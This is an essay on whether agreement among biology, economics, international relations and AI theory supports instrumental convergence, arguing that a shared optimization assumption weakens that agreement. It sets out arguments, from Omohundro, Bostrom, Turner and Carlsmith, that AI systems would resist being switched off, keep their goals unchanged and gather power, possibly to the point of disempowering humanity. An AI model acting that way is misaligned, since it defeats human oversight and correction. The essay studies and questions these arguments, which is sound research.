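# Shared optimization modeling and the apparent agreement on instrumental convergence

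## What do biology, economics, international relations and AI theory seem to agree on?

Instrumental convergence is the claim in AI theory that agents with widely different final goals will tend to pursue the same intermediate means, such as survival, resources and power. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and power is the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. For some researchers, the claim is the main reason to expect that a very capable AI system could come into conflict with people even if nobody gave it a hostile goal. Its defenders often cite examples from outside AI. Bacteria multiply until the food runs out, companies buy up their rivals, and empires annex their neighbors. Biologists, economists and scholars of international relations have theories that lead them to expect such behavior, so all four fields seem to have reached the same conclusion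 while studying different subjects.

How strong that agreement is as evidence depends on how theorists reached it. The standard theory in each field assumes that its subject is an optimizer: organisms maximize fitness, firms maximize profit, states maximize security or power, and AI agents maximize reward. If power-seeking follows from that assumption almost by itself, theorists in the four fields would agree on it regardless of what organisms, firms, states and AI agents are really like.

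### From useful to catastrophic

*The basic AI drives*, by the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro (2008), argues that advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro 2009), the transcript of a short lecture on the paper, illustrates this with a chess-playing robot, though the reasoning doesn't depend on chess. A robot that is switched off plays no more chess, so being switched off is a very bad outcome by the robot's own standard, and it will act to prevent it. Extra space, time, matter and free energy would help it play more or better chess, so it will try to get them.

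The philosopher Nick Bostrom named the idea and gave it its usual wording in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Some things raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, better cognition, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests a felt urge. People have no urge to file tax returns, but filing them is a fairly convergent instrumental goal because it averts trouble that would get in the way of most other aims.

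Bostrom's sentence has a "so" in the middle of it, and a good deal hangs on that word. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, breaks the thesis into claims of increasing strength:

- **Goal Realization:** there are things that would help an agent achieve its final goal, for a wide range of goals and situations.
- **Goal Pursuit:** a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things.
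- **Catastrophic Goal Pursuit:** they would be likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently disempower humanity.

Goal Realization is the easiest to accept, though even it has limits. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) finds at least some truth in the claim that power is a convergent goal. But Tarsney doubts that the claim predicts much, because an agent's options can't always be ranked by power without substantive information about its final goals. Tarsney finds the claim more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power.

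Moving from Goal Realization to Goal Pursuit takes a further argument. Thorstad gives the example of money, which would help with many of Thorstad's goals. Thorstad still wouldn't necessarily rob a bank if sure of getting away with it, because those goals also include other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. An agent with several goals may therefore reject a means that would help with some of them. Thorstad notes that many arguments for this step rely on the assumption that AI agents are well modeled as having goals and optimizing them, often by maximizing expected utility (the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability).

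The other fields could provide evidence about Goal Pursuit, which is a claim about what agents do. Organisms, firms and states have long records of behavior, and if they reliably seek resources and power, that seems like a reason to expect AI agents to do the same. Goal Realization hardly needs such evidence, since one can see that money or energy is useful without watching anyone pursue it. The evidence is a poorer guide to Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, because reinvesting profits shows that a firm wants resources, but not how far it would go to get them.

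### How writers bring the fields together

The mixing of fields began with Omohundro. His lecture uses the expected utility theorem from economics, under which an agent must behave as if it maximizes expected utility or others can exploit it. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles and waste energy. Economic rivals have an incentive to find such flaws and profit from them. Competing species also exploit each other's irrationalities, and natural selection tends to remove them. Omohundro argues that a self-improving AI system would go further and fix weaknesses that no rival had yet found. He uses economics and biology as reasons to treat agents as optimizers, not as records of power-seeking.

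Someone looking for a lesson common to biology and economics could also settle on cooperation. Omohundro (2009) stresses it in *Co-opetition in Economics, Biology, and AI*, noting that organelles joined to form complex cells, cells to form bodies, and organisms to form hives, tribes and countries. What the fields seem to agree on therefore depends partly on which examples are chosen.

The widest range of examples comes from the online comments on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, by the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith. A reader named Koen objected that Carlsmith treated AI systems too much as products of evolution and too little as products of design. Koen wrote that a whole body of work shows that "evolved systems are often power-seeking". When Carlsmith asked which work, Koen cited Alex Turner's theorems about reward-maximizing agents, which Koen took to support a larger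 body of reasoning by analogy, including Omohundro's paper. But Koen mainly had in mind the extensive literature on kings and empires. Koen added that many organisms, including bacteria and plants, expand to consume all available resources if they can, for instance where no predators limit them.

These examples have less in common than the phrase "evolved systems" suggests. Turner's theorems are about ideal agents, which don't evolve. Kings are people, and empires grow by conquest and administration. Bacteria did evolve, but their "power" consists of eating and dividing, and Koen's remark about predators concerns the environment as much as the bacteria. Koen also didn't advocate the view that AI will inevitably seek power. The comment went on to recommend AI designs that avoid or cap power-seeking, so even a critic of that view could take the pattern across domains as known.

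Turner had made a different sort of comparison in the same discussion, suggesting that power-seeking may resemble convergent evolution, and also the way image-recognition networks tend to learn edge detectors, which the visual cortex has as well. Turner called these thoughts very rough. *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (Turner, Smith, Shah and colleagues, 2019) also mentions convergent evolution, in which similar features such as flight evolve independently at different times. The comparison is reasonable, but it concerns a shared pattern in which one tool is useful for many problems, and the wings of birds and bats are not evidence that either animal seeks power.

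Writers on AI risk borrow most directly from international relations. Structural realists such as John Mearsheimer hold that states compete for power because no authority above them can protect them, and that fear alone is enough to make a state seek more power. These writers apply almost the same reasoning to machines. They argue that an agent that wants only to survive often has reason to gather power if others may attack it and it cannot rely on anyone to retaliate on its behalf. They cite Mearsheimer for this and support the conclusion with OpenAI's hide-and-seek agents, which learned to build shelters although they were rewarded only for staying hidden.

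In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) write that analysts' reasons for expecting advanced AI to pursue power and autonomy "resemble arguments in neorealist international relations theory" (neorealism is another name for structural realism). They list some of these reasons. States will demand AI that serves their own interests, so the most powerful systems will probably come from states that want more influence. States that do not put power first will lose influence to those that do, which is a selection argument of the kind biologists use. Finally, power, resources and the ability to survive will help an AI system achieve almost any goal. Rendall and colleagues claim only a resemblance, but a reader who meets a theory of states, a selection argument and instrumental convergence within a few sentences is likely to feel that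 each supports the others.

Some authors are more careful to keep the arguments apart. Bostrom discusses the human desire for resources but does not rely on it. People accumulate wealth largely for social reasons, such as status and influence, and a superintelligence with no social rivals would lack those reasons. Bostrom expects it to accumulate resources anyway, because mature technology could turn matter and energy to almost any purpose at a steadily falling cost. *The Selfish Machine* also separates the arguments. It presents instrumental convergence as one of two replies to people who think that AI systems will not seek power because they did not evolve, and this reply does not depend on natural selection. Carlsmith (2022), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, answers the same objection by pointing out that some versions of it do not address the instrumental argument. Carlsmith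 adds that some training methods resemble evolution anyway, such as the "league" of competing players that DeepMind used to train AlphaStar, its program for the video game StarCraft II.

The best-known version of the thesis does not depend on agreement between fields, so a flaw in that agreement would not refute it. But these authors treat evolution and the usefulness of power as separate reasons to expect the same behavior. If both depend on assuming that the agent is an optimizer, they are less separate than they look.

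### What an optimization model is

An optimization model predicts behavior by assuming that its subject picks the available option that scores highest on some measure. It has three parts: the options, the constraints that rule some of them out, and the objective, which is the measure the subject maximizes. Suppose a commuter can walk, cycle, catch the bus or hire a taxi, but has only five dollars and half an hour, which rules out the taxi and the walk. If the model assumes she maximizes minutes of sleep, and cycling takes twenty minutes while the bus takes thirty, it predicts that she cycles.

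Now suppose she takes the bus. The modeler could conclude that she doesn't optimize, or could make her choice optimal again by finding a constraint (the bicycle has a flat tire) or revising the objective (she likes to read on the way). Such revisions are legitimate, and the revised model may well be right. But a modeler who always revises will never find anything that fails to optimize.

The model also doesn't require the commuter to calculate anything. As-if optimization means treating a system as though it maximized something, without claiming that it calculates or has a goal, so biologists can apply the same mathematics to bacteria. The main rival is satisficing, which means accepting the first option that is good enough instead of searching for the best. The difference affects whether we should expect an agent to seek power. The commuter would take a free taxi pass whether she maximized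 sleep, maximized comfort or hated rain. But if she satisfices and already has a bus that gets her to work on time, she may not bother.

### Agreement and its causes

Consilience is the support a hypothesis gains when separate bodies of evidence, gathered for other purposes, all point to it. The nineteenth-century philosopher of science William Whewell coined the term. Suppose a doctor takes a patient's temperature with four thermometers from four makers, and all of them read 39 degrees. Four separate faults of the same size would be a strange coincidence, so the patient probably has a fever. But if the doctor then learns that all four makers calibrated their thermometers against the same reference thermometer, which nobody has checked, the four readings are only slightly stronger evidence of a fever than one would be.

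The common-cause hypothesis is that biology, economics, international relations and AI theory agree on instrumental convergence because they share a modeling assumption, whether or not their conclusion is true. The conclusion may well be true. Doubts about the shared assumption weaken one reason to believe it, which is the fields' agreement, but they give no reason to think it false.

Appealing to observations may not avoid the problem, because observations can be theory-laden, which means that they depend on the theory someone used to produce or describe them. Historians of any school can accept that Rome annexed Egypt in 30 BC, but "Rome sought power in Egypt" already contains an explanation. Similarly, "the colony maximizes its intake" is an interpretation of a bacterial colony's measured growth curve. Someone who collects cases of power-seeking from several fields may be collecting interpretations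 like these, which already contain the assumption the cases were supposed to test.

The worry can now be set out as an argument.

1. Writers cite agreement among biology, economics, international relations and AI theory as support for instrumental convergence.
2. The standard theory in each field assumes that its subject optimizes some objective before anyone looks at evidence about power.
3. Given that assumption and a few modest facts about the environment, power-seeking follows for a wide range of objectives.
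4. The fields share the assumption because modelers borrowed it or found it convenient. The evidence in each field did not separately force it on them.
5. So theorists in the four fields would probably have agreed even if real organisms, firms, states and AI agents had no general tendency to seek power.
6. The evidence that does not depend on optimization models is too thin to make up for this.
7. The agreement therefore adds little to the case for instrumental convergence beyond what one of the fields supplies alone.

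An opponent could argue that optimization leads to power-seeking only under many additional conditions. An organism that maximizes its offspring in a poor habitat may do best by staying small and needing little. If so, a biologist whose model does produce resource-seeking has learned something about the habitat rather than just restated an assumption, and agreement between fields would be stronger evidence. An opponent could also argue that optimization is a real feature of these systems. Selection removes unfit organisms, bankruptcy removes badly run firms, and training changes AI agents that score poorly, so modelers in different fields may assume optimization because it is there. Omohundro's point about exploitation is an early version of this second reply, which is probably the most serious one because it accepts that the fields share an assumption but denies that this is a defect.

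Few authors have stated this worry in print. Thorstad comes nearest, with the remark about modeling AI agents as optimizers, but then pursues other objections. Thorstad also draws on the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who argues that nobody can show that agents will seek power in a troubling way without more substantive assumptions about what they are like and what they want. Gallow's objection concerns how much the argument has to assume, while the worry here is that one assumption shared by four fields gets counted four times. The writer Maciej Ceglowski jokes, in a passage Carlsmith quotes, that AI believers in Silicon Valley seem to be working through Bostrom's list of convergent goals themselves. Ceglowski looks for the common cause in the theorists' surroundings, not in their models. The rest of the case has to come from philosophers of science who ask when agreement between models is evidence,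 and from critics of optimization within the separate fields, who were mostly arguing about other things.

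## When does agreement between models count as evidence?

Scientists deliberately put false assumptions into their models because a complete model would be too complicated to use. So any result might reflect the simplifications rather than the world. In 1966 the ecologist Richard Levins suggested checking for this by building several models of the same phenomenon that share a biological assumption but simplify in different ways, and seeing whether they lead to similar results. If they do, the result probably doesn't depend on the details of any one model. Levins called such a result a robust theorem. His phrase for the idea, "our truth is the intersection of independent lies", became something of a shibboleth for advocates of the method, according to *The epistemic value of independent lies* (Harris, 2021).

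The philosopher William Wimsatt (1981), in *Robustness, Reliability, and Overdetermination*, extended the idea from models to any way of finding something out, including the senses, instruments and experiments. Wimsatt requires these ways to be at least partly independent of each other. If a conclusion has *m* separate derivations, each with probability *p* of failing, and the failures are independent, the probability that all of them fail is *p* to the power *m*. Three derivations that each have a one in five chance of failing will all fail only 0.8 percent of the time. (This isn't quite the probability that the conclusion is false, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion.) A single derivation becomes less reliable as it gets longer. If each of its *m* steps can go wrong with probability *p*, it succeeds with probability (1 − *p*) to the power *m*, so ten steps with a 5 percent risk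 each will all hold only about 60 percent of the time. Wimsatt advises that "fallible thinkers should avoid long serial chains of reasoning" and look for several short ones.

If the three derivations above share a step that has a 10 percent chance of being wrong, the probability that all three fail rises from 0.8 percent to almost 11 percent. Adding more derivations that use the same step can never bring it below 10 percent. Wimsatt calls agreement that looks independent but comes from a shared, unnoticed assumption "illusory robustness." He warns that even the best investigators can miss such a failure of independence for a long time, and gives an example from evolutionary biology.

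### Twelve models of group selection

Group selection is natural selection between groups, in which groups with some trait last longer or found more new groups than those without it. In the 1960s biologists argued over whether it could preserve altruistic traits, which help the group but disadvantage the individual. In one influential model by John Maynard Smith (1964), which Hey (2011) describes in *Meta-heuristic Strategies in Scientific Judgment*, a pair of mice colonizes each haystack and their descendants breed there until the harvest. All the mice then mix and pair off at random to colonize the next year's haystacks. Selfish mice always displace altruists in a mixed haystack, but a purely altruistic haystack produces 1 + *b* times as many mice as a selfish one.

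If a fraction *P* of this year's haystacks is altruistic, altruists will make up *P*(1 + *b*)/(1 + *bP*) of the scattering mice. A haystack is altruistic next year only if both of its founders are, so the new fraction of altruistic haystacks is the square of the altruists' share of the mice. If altruistic haystacks are twice as productive (*b* = 1) and half of the haystacks start out altruistic, the fraction falls to 44 percent the next year and 38 percent the year after. It also shrinks from any other starting point. Maynard Smith found that altruism could spread if altruists mated mostly with each other, but he thought that species rarely live in so many small and isolated groups.

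Other biologists built their own models, with different mathematics, and almost all concluded that group selection was possible but needed extreme conditions that seldom occur in nature. By 1976 Maynard Smith was calling this the orthodox view. This agreement looked like a clear example of what Levins had recommended.

Meanwhile the biologist Michael Wade was testing group selection on flour beetles. He set up 192 populations of 16 adults each and split them into four treatments of 48 populations. After 37 days, long enough for an egg to become an adult, he counted the adults and chose the founders of the next generation. In the "high" treatment, he divided the largest population into as many new groups of 16 as it would make, then the second largest, and so on until there were 48 new groups. The "low" treatment did the same starting with the smallest population. In a third treatment, he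 picked the parent populations at random. In the control treatment, every population contributed 16 random adults to the next generation, so selection could act only on individuals. The experiment ran for nine generations.

By the third generation, the "high" populations averaged over 40 more adults than the control populations, and the "low" ones averaged 30 fewer. By the fifth generation, the "high" populations were more than 100 adults ahead. Group selection could even overpower opposing individual selection under a wide range of conditions.

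That was hard to square with the models, so Wade went back to them. Wade's review, published in 1978, covered twelve. Most of their simplifying assumptions differed, but five kept turning up:

- A single gene is responsible for the trait.
- Migrants from all groups enter one common pool, and new groups draw their members from it at random.
- A group sends out the same number of migrants however large it is.
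- Groups come to differ mainly through genetic drift, meaning chance changes in how common a gene is.
- Selection between groups works against selection within them.

Each of the twelve models contained at least three of these assumptions, and five models contained all five. According to Wimsatt, each assumption is biologically unrealistic and separately weakens group selection. With a migrant pool, every new group is a random sample from the same mixture, so a successful group can't found new groups that resemble it, and group selection has almost no effect. This happens at every harvest in Maynard Smith's mouse model. Under the assumption about migrant numbers, a large, thriving group leaves no more descendants than a struggling one. Groups can then differ in how long they last but not in how fast they reproduce, and differences in reproduction usually matter more to selection.

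Hey is a little kinder to the modelers. The claim that the two kinds of selection work against each other holds for some traits but not others, and none of the assumptions on the list is unreasonable as a starting point. The trouble was that later modelers elaborated the mathematics without replacing the assumptions. Wade suggested an alternative to the migrant pool, a "propagule pool", in which larger groups contribute more colonists, and migrants from different groups don't all interbreed. He thought most real migrations fall somewhere between the two.

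Some of the modelers were sympathetic to group selection, yet they made the same damaging assumptions as its opponents. Wimsatt attributes this to shared habits of simplification, such as simplifying a system's environment before the system itself and treating a group as just a collection of individuals. The migrant pool also made the mathematics easier. The common-cause hypothesis about the four fields therefore doesn't require a bias in favor of power-seeking, only that modelers in all four found the same assumption convenient.

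Wade's beetle experiment didn't settle whether group selection matters in nature, because the populations were completely isolated, a condition the models had also shown to favor group selection, and an experimenter did the selecting. Later laboratory work has produced similar results. Charles Goodnight, a student of Wade's, reviewed it and concluded that group selection had been effective in every experiment, according to ProSocial World's *Truth and Reconciliation for Group Selection 14*, an advocate's account. But in 2013, a quail study, *Multilevel Selection with Kin and Non-Kin Groups, Experimental Results with Japanese Quail*, reported that most biologists still thought classical group selection an improbable route to cooperation. So the twelve models may have been right about nature, but their agreement was weak evidence that they were.

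Levin and Kilmer (1974) got a result that seemed to count against group selection. They did not draw the usual conclusion that group selection should be rejected, because they believed that biologists should reject a hypothesis on empirical grounds.

### What can agreeing models confirm?

A more basic worry about Levins's method would remain even if the modelers had varied their assumptions properly. Every model in the set contains falsehoods, and Steven Orzack and Elliott Sober (1993) asked why agreement among false models should count as evidence about the world. If we know that one model in a set is true, even without knowing which, whatever follows from all of them must be true. Otherwise, the agreement may only reflect something the models have in common.

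Michael Weisberg (2006) expects less from robustness. Weisberg's main example, which Harris works through, is the standard model of predators and prey:

d*V*/d*t* = *rV* − *aVP*

d*P*/d*t* = *baVP* − *mP*

Here *V* is the number of prey and *P* is the number of predators. Prey multiply at rate *r*, predators die at rate *m*, *a* measures how well predators catch prey, and *b* measures how well they turn prey into more predators. Both numbers hold steady when *V* = *m*/(*ab*) and *P* = *r*/*a*. A pesticide that kills both species raises *m* and lowers *r*, so there will be more prey and fewer predators. The result still holds when modelers limit the prey population's growth, or simulate individual animals instead of using these equations. Weisberg's robust theorem is the conditional claim that, other things being equal, a general pesticide will help the prey if predators and prey affect each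 other in this way. Weisberg thinks comparing models helps us find such theorems but doesn't confirm them. In his view, the confirmation comes from whatever evidence justifies biologists in using this kind of model.

The corresponding theorem for the four fields would be that if a system optimizes, it will seek power, other things being equal. Agreement among models of organisms, firms, states and AI agents could help us find this theorem. It couldn't show that any of these systems optimizes, just as no number of predator-prey models could show that lynx eat hares.

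Jaakko Kuorikoski, Aki Lehtinen and Caterina Marchionni (2010) defend a stronger view. They separate the assumptions that describe a causal mechanism from tractability assumptions, which modelers add only to make the mathematics manageable. If a result survives when modelers swap one tractability assumption for another, we can be more confident that it comes from the mechanism. This requires the tractability assumptions to be independent in the sense that, given that the result is correct, the probability of deriving it with one does not depend on whether anyone has derived it with another. Jay Odenbaugh and Anna Alexandrova (2011) replied that claims of such independence are greatly exaggerated.

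Harris thinks this criticism is too weak, because it suggests that the independence fails only in practice. The models share their core mechanism by design. Anyone who learns that one predator-prey model gives the pesticide result will expect the next one to give it too, so the derivations can't be independent in the required sense. Harris then considers a weaker condition, that the derivations be independent given that the mechanism causes the result. This condition also fails in most cases, because the models usually share several tractability assumptions as well.

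Harris also explains that the original idea is appealing because models that agree seem like bathroom scales that agree, or like the doctor's four thermometers. But a person's weight causes the readings on the scales, while a lake full of fish doesn't cause a derivation on paper, so the truth of a conclusion doesn't by itself explain why several models lead to it. Similarly, the behavior of real firms affects an economist's model only to the extent that the economist built or corrected the model to fit it.

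*Derivational Robustness and Independence*, a reply to Harris, accepts that the independence condition fails but argues that robustness can be useful without it. If a modeler suspects that a particular false assumption produced a result, deriving the result again without that assumption shows that the assumption wasn't necessary. This justifies a small increase in confidence. High confidence requires every assumption in the family of models to be either true or demonstrably irrelevant to the result. In the paper's example, two equations each combine a component of their own with a shared component, *G*. Getting the same result from both shows that it doesn't depend on either separate component, but it could still depend on *G*. If *G* is false, the increase in confidence has no real value.

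If biologists derive resource-seeking from fitness, economists from profit, and international relations scholars from security, then no single objective is responsible for the result. That matters because instrumental convergence is a claim about widely different goals. But all of the models assume that the subject maximizes something, so comparing them can't rule out that this assumption produces the result.

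### How much a shared assumption costs

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose that researchers in each of four fields will report power-seeking with probability 0.9 if the tendency is real and 0.3 if it isn't. The strength of a piece of evidence is its likelihood ratio, which is the probability of getting the evidence if the hypothesis is true divided by the probability of getting it if the hypothesis is false. One report has a ratio of 0.9/0.3, or 3. If the fields are independent, four reports have a combined ratio of 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81. Someone who started at 50 percent should end up about 99 percent sure that the tendency is real.

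Now suppose there is a 50 percent chance that a shared framework guarantees the report in every field, whatever the organisms, firms, states and AI agents are like. If the tendency is real, the probability of four reports is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9⁴, or 0.828. If it isn't, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3⁴, or 0.504. The ratio is now only 1.64, and the undecided person should end up 62 percent sure that the tendency is real.

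| Reports (invented numbers) | Ratio if the fields are independent | Ratio with an even chance of forcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One field, power-seeking | 3 | 1.46 |
| Two fields, both power-seeking | 9 | 1.66 |
| Three fields, all power-seeking | 27 | 1.68 |
| Four fields, all power-seeking | 81 | 1.64 |
| Three power-seeking, one dissent | 3.86 | 3.86 |

If the fields are independent, the dissent in the bottom row weakens the evidence for the hypothesis, cutting the ratio from 81 to 3.86. But if a shared framework might have forced the report in every field, the dissent strengthens the evidence. Such a framework would have forced the report in the fourth field too, so the dissent rules this out, and the other three reports count in full.

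An even chance of forcing may be too high. At 10 percent, the ratio for four agreeing fields is 6.4. At 1 percent it is 37, which is still less than half of the original 81. The example also assumes that forcing affects either every field or none. If a framework could capture three fields and miss the fourth, one dissent would prove much less. Finally, the example assumes that forcing is equally likely whether or not the tendency is real, but researchers may be more likely to adopt the framework where it fits. If the chance of forcing is 60 percent when the tendency is real and 40 percent when it isn't, the ratio for four agreeing fields is 2.1, which is higher than 1.64 but still far below 81.

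With an even chance of forcing, the ratio is slightly lower for four agreeing fields than for three. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyzes the same effect in police line-ups. In experiments that Gunn and colleagues draw on, witnesses failed to pick out a guilty person 48 percent of the time, and they estimate that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13 percent of the time. They then add a small chance that the line-up is biased, for instance because the suspect stands out. In a biased line-up, each witness picks the suspect 90 percent of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely beforehand and one line-up in a hundred is biased, no number of unanimous witnesses can make guilt 95 percent probable. If only one in ten thousand is biased, the probability of guilt peaks at five witnesses, and ten who agree are weaker evidence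 than three. Witnesses are so unreliable that a long unanimous run is more likely to come from a biased line-up than from witnesses remembering correctly.

Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Jewish high court, which had 23 judges for ordinary capital cases. If all of them found the defendant guilty, the defendant went free.

A post on a Columbia University statistics blog with nearly the same title, *Too good to be true*, calls most of the conclusions reasonable but disputes the line-up result, suggesting that it may depend on an assumption of independence. The result does assume that witnesses in a fair line-up make mistakes independently, which makes ten correct identifications in a row very rare even when the suspect is guilty. If some culprits have unforgettable faces, long unanimous runs would be more common in fair line-ups and less suspicious.

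The objection is weaker against the example of the four fields. If the tendency is real, four independent fields would all report it about two times in three, so their unanimity isn't strange, and the ratio falls only from 1.68 to 1.64 when the fourth field joins in. Nearly all of the loss comes from the ceiling on the ratio. If there is an even chance that the framework forces the result, the ratio for unanimous reports never exceeds 1.68, however many fields there are. Raising it further requires evidence about whether the framework forces the result, or evidence from someone who doesn't use the framework, as Wade's beetle experiments did for group selection.

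## How did four fields come to model their subjects as optimizers?

Wade found the assumptions behind the group selection models by comparing twelve papers. Doing the same for biology, economics, international relations and AI theory requires looking at their history. The common-cause hypothesis is more plausible if the optimization assumption could have spread from one field to another. The fields borrowed a good deal, mostly from economics, and several of the borrowers said so at the time.

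### Economics and the balloon

Economics was the first of the four fields to model its subjects as optimizers. Samuelson's Nobel lecture, *Maximum Principles in Analytical Economics* (1970), traces the mathematics of maximum profit to Augustin Cournot in 1838. Samuelson's *Foundations of Economic Analysis* (1947) turned maximization into a program in which economists would assume that firms and consumers maximize something, then derive statements about prices and quantities that data could contradict. According to *Revisiting Samuelson's Foundations of Economic Analysis* (Backhouse, 2014), Samuelson's book did much to define how economists did theory for many years after the Second World War.

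Samuelson got part of his method from physics. His teacher at Harvard, Edwin Wilson, had been the last student of Willard Gibbs, a founder of thermodynamics. If you squeeze a balloon, its volume shrinks. Wilson remarked that this was more "a mathematical theorem about surfaces" of a certain shape than a fact about gases. The theorem should then hold for anything that maximizes over such a surface, so Samuelson replaced the pressure with the wage and the volume with the amount of labor a firm hires. When the wage rises, a profit-maximizing firm hires less labor, and it cuts labor at least as much if it can also change how much land it rents. Carvajalino (2019), in *Edwin B. Wilson, More Than a Catalytic Influence for Paul Samuelson's Foundations*, finds Wilson's influence throughout *Foundations*, including in its definition of a stable equilibrium.

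Samuelson used the assumption to derive testable predictions. If a firm buys 99 different inputs, each input's price might affect the quantity it buys of every input, which makes 9,801 separate effects to measure. If the firm maximizes profit (and a few regularity conditions hold), the effect of price *i* on quantity *j* must equal the effect of price *j* on quantity *i*, so at most 4,950 of the effects can be distinct. In Samuelson's example, if a higher fertilizer price always makes the firm buy more caviar, a higher caviar price must make it buy more fertilizer. He had never seen anyone run that experiment, but its result could contradict the prediction.

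Samuelson also acknowledged that treating a problem as maximization can be convenient. While working on cocoa prices, he was stuck on a system of equations until he remembered that he could read them as the conditions for a maximum, which let him solve the problem. He denied that convenience was the only value of maximum principles, and warned against crediting a falling apple with "consciously deliberative minimizing". He took mathematics from thermodynamics, but had little patience with economists who look for an economic counterpart to entropy.

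### Biology lends and borrows

Ideas had passed between economics and biology long before this. Darwin credited the economist Thomas Malthus with the idea that populations outgrow their food, which led him to natural selection. A century later, economists applied selection to firms. *Evolutionary Logics of Strategy and Organization* quotes Armen Alchian's 1950 version: "Like the biologist, the economist predicts the effects of environmental changes" on the survivors, whatever each firm knows about its own costs. In 1953 Milton Friedman used "natural selection", in quotation marks, to defend the assumption that firms maximize returns. Alchian had made the weaker claim that survivors do better than their rivals, not that they do as well as possible.

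Economists had been using the idea of maximization since Cournot, and this borrowing gave them a reason to keep it when critics pointed out that businesspeople don't behave that way.

Biologists borrowed game theory from economics in 1973, when John Maynard Smith and George Price published *The Logic of Animal Conflict*. Its central idea is the evolutionarily stable strategy, roughly a way of behaving such that, if most of a population follows it, no rare alternative has higher fitness. Maynard Smith and Price said they derived the idea partly from game theory and partly from work by Robert MacArthur and William Hamilton on the sex ratio. Game theory owed its place in economics to *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, a 1944 book by the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern. In the biological version, fitness replaces the players' utility and selection replaces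 their reasoning, so the theory also applies to animals that don't reason, such as beetles.

### States as firms, machines as economic agents

Kenneth Waltz did the same for international relations in *Theory of International Politics* (1979), the founding text of structural realism. He modeled states on firms and the international system on a market. He defended the analogy by arguing that a theorist may take a theory from a field where it is well developed and apply it to one where it isn't, provided the two have similar structures. He also made clear that the assumption came before the evidence, writing that theories of this type, in economics or in international politics, assume the actors' motives and do not describe them realistically.

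The expected utility theorem that Omohundro applied to AI systems comes from a book by von Neumann and Morgenstern. Suppose an agent can compare any two gambles, has no circular preferences, doesn't treat any outcome as infinitely better or worse than another, and doesn't change its preference between two gambles when the same third gamble is mixed into both. The theorem shows that we can then assign numbers to the outcomes so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected number. Omohundro's driver, who goes around in circles, violates the second condition. Von Neumann and Morgenstern were describing a rational participant in an economy, and Omohundro argued that self-improving machines would come to resemble one. Biologists drew on the same book for its game theory.

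### Bellman's equation

A second source of optimization in AI theory was dynamic programming, which the mathematician Richard Bellman developed at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. Dynamic programming is a method for choosing a series of actions when each one affects the options that come later. It starts with the last choice and works backward.

Suppose a small bird needs two units of fat to survive a winter night and has one. In each hour before dark it can feed in the open, where it always gains a unit but a hawk kills it one time in ten, or in a bush, where it is safe but gains a unit only half the time. (The numbers are invented, and the bird burns no fat during the day.) With one hour left, its chance of surviving the night is 90 percent in the open and 50 percent in the bush, so it should feed in the open. With two hours left, feeding in the open still gives it a 90 percent chance.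 If it tries the bush first, half the time it gains the second unit and survives, and half the time it has one hour left and a 90 percent chance in the open. Its overall chance is then 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9, or 95 percent, so it should start in the bush and go into the open only if it gains nothing in the first hour.

Written out for any number of hours and any level of fat, the calculation is

*V*(*x*, *t*) = max over *a* of Σ *P*(*x′* | *x*, *a*) *V*(*x′*, *t* + 1)

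where *x* is the bird's condition (including whether it is alive), *t* is the time, *a* is an action, *P* is the probability that the action leads to the new condition *x′*, and *V* is the best chance of survival from there. In the 1980s Alasdair Houston and John McNamara brought models of this sort into behavioral ecology, the study of how behavior helps animals survive and breed. So did Colin Clark, who had previously worked on the economics of fisheries.

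If we replace survival with reward, add the reward collected at each step, and usually count later rewards for less, we get the central equation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which agents learn by trial and error to collect reward. Christopher Watkins joined trial-and-error learning to Bellman's mathematics in a 1989 thesis. When Clark surveyed dynamic models of animal behavior in the journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* in 1991, one of the published replies came from Andrew Barto, a founder of reinforcement learning. Turner's theorems, which Koen cited alongside bacteria and empires, also measure power by what an agent could achieve if it solved Bellman's problem perfectly. So when models of foraging birds and of reward-maximizing agents point the same way, it is partly because they share an equation.

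### Schoemaker's question

Schoemaker (1991) took up the general question in the same journal's next issue, in *The quest for optimality*. He noted that scientists use optimality to explain utility maximization in economics, least effort in physics, entropy in chemistry and survival of the fittest in biology. He asked commentators to what extent optimality is an organizing principle of nature, a set of loosely connected techniques, a norm for rational choice, a metaphysical way of looking at the world, or something else.

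An example from physics makes the choice between these look harder. Fermat's principle is that light takes the quickest path between two points. Samuelson gives the example of a toe in a bathtub, which looks out of place because light travels more slowly in water than in air and bends at the surface. The principle predicts the bend exactly, but it also follows from Maxwell's theory of electromagnetism, in which nothing compares paths or prefers one. So an optimization model can make exact predictions about something that has no goals.

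Schoemaker worried mainly that optimality explanations are too flexible. He used the economists' assumption of rationality to illustrate three biases that can result: selective search for confirming evidence, after-the-fact rationalization, and confusing prediction with explanation. A list of bacteria, empires and corporate takeovers that leaves out the organisms and firms that stay small is clearly open to the charge of selective search.

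*The eureka fallacy of optimization* (2025), a blog post, gives a good example of after-the-fact rationalization. Its author had agreed to mentor a young academic, and denied doing it for favors, a better CV or reputation. An imaginary colleague who believes in optimization replies that the author was just following a norm, and that the norm evolved to keep people's commitments in balance. The explanation now has a culture optimizing over years instead of a person optimizing over seconds, and it has become too vague to check. Samuelson complained about the same habit among Austrian economists, who insisted that people maximize utility but could only define utility as whatever people turned out to maximize. He said this left only the claim that "people do what they do".

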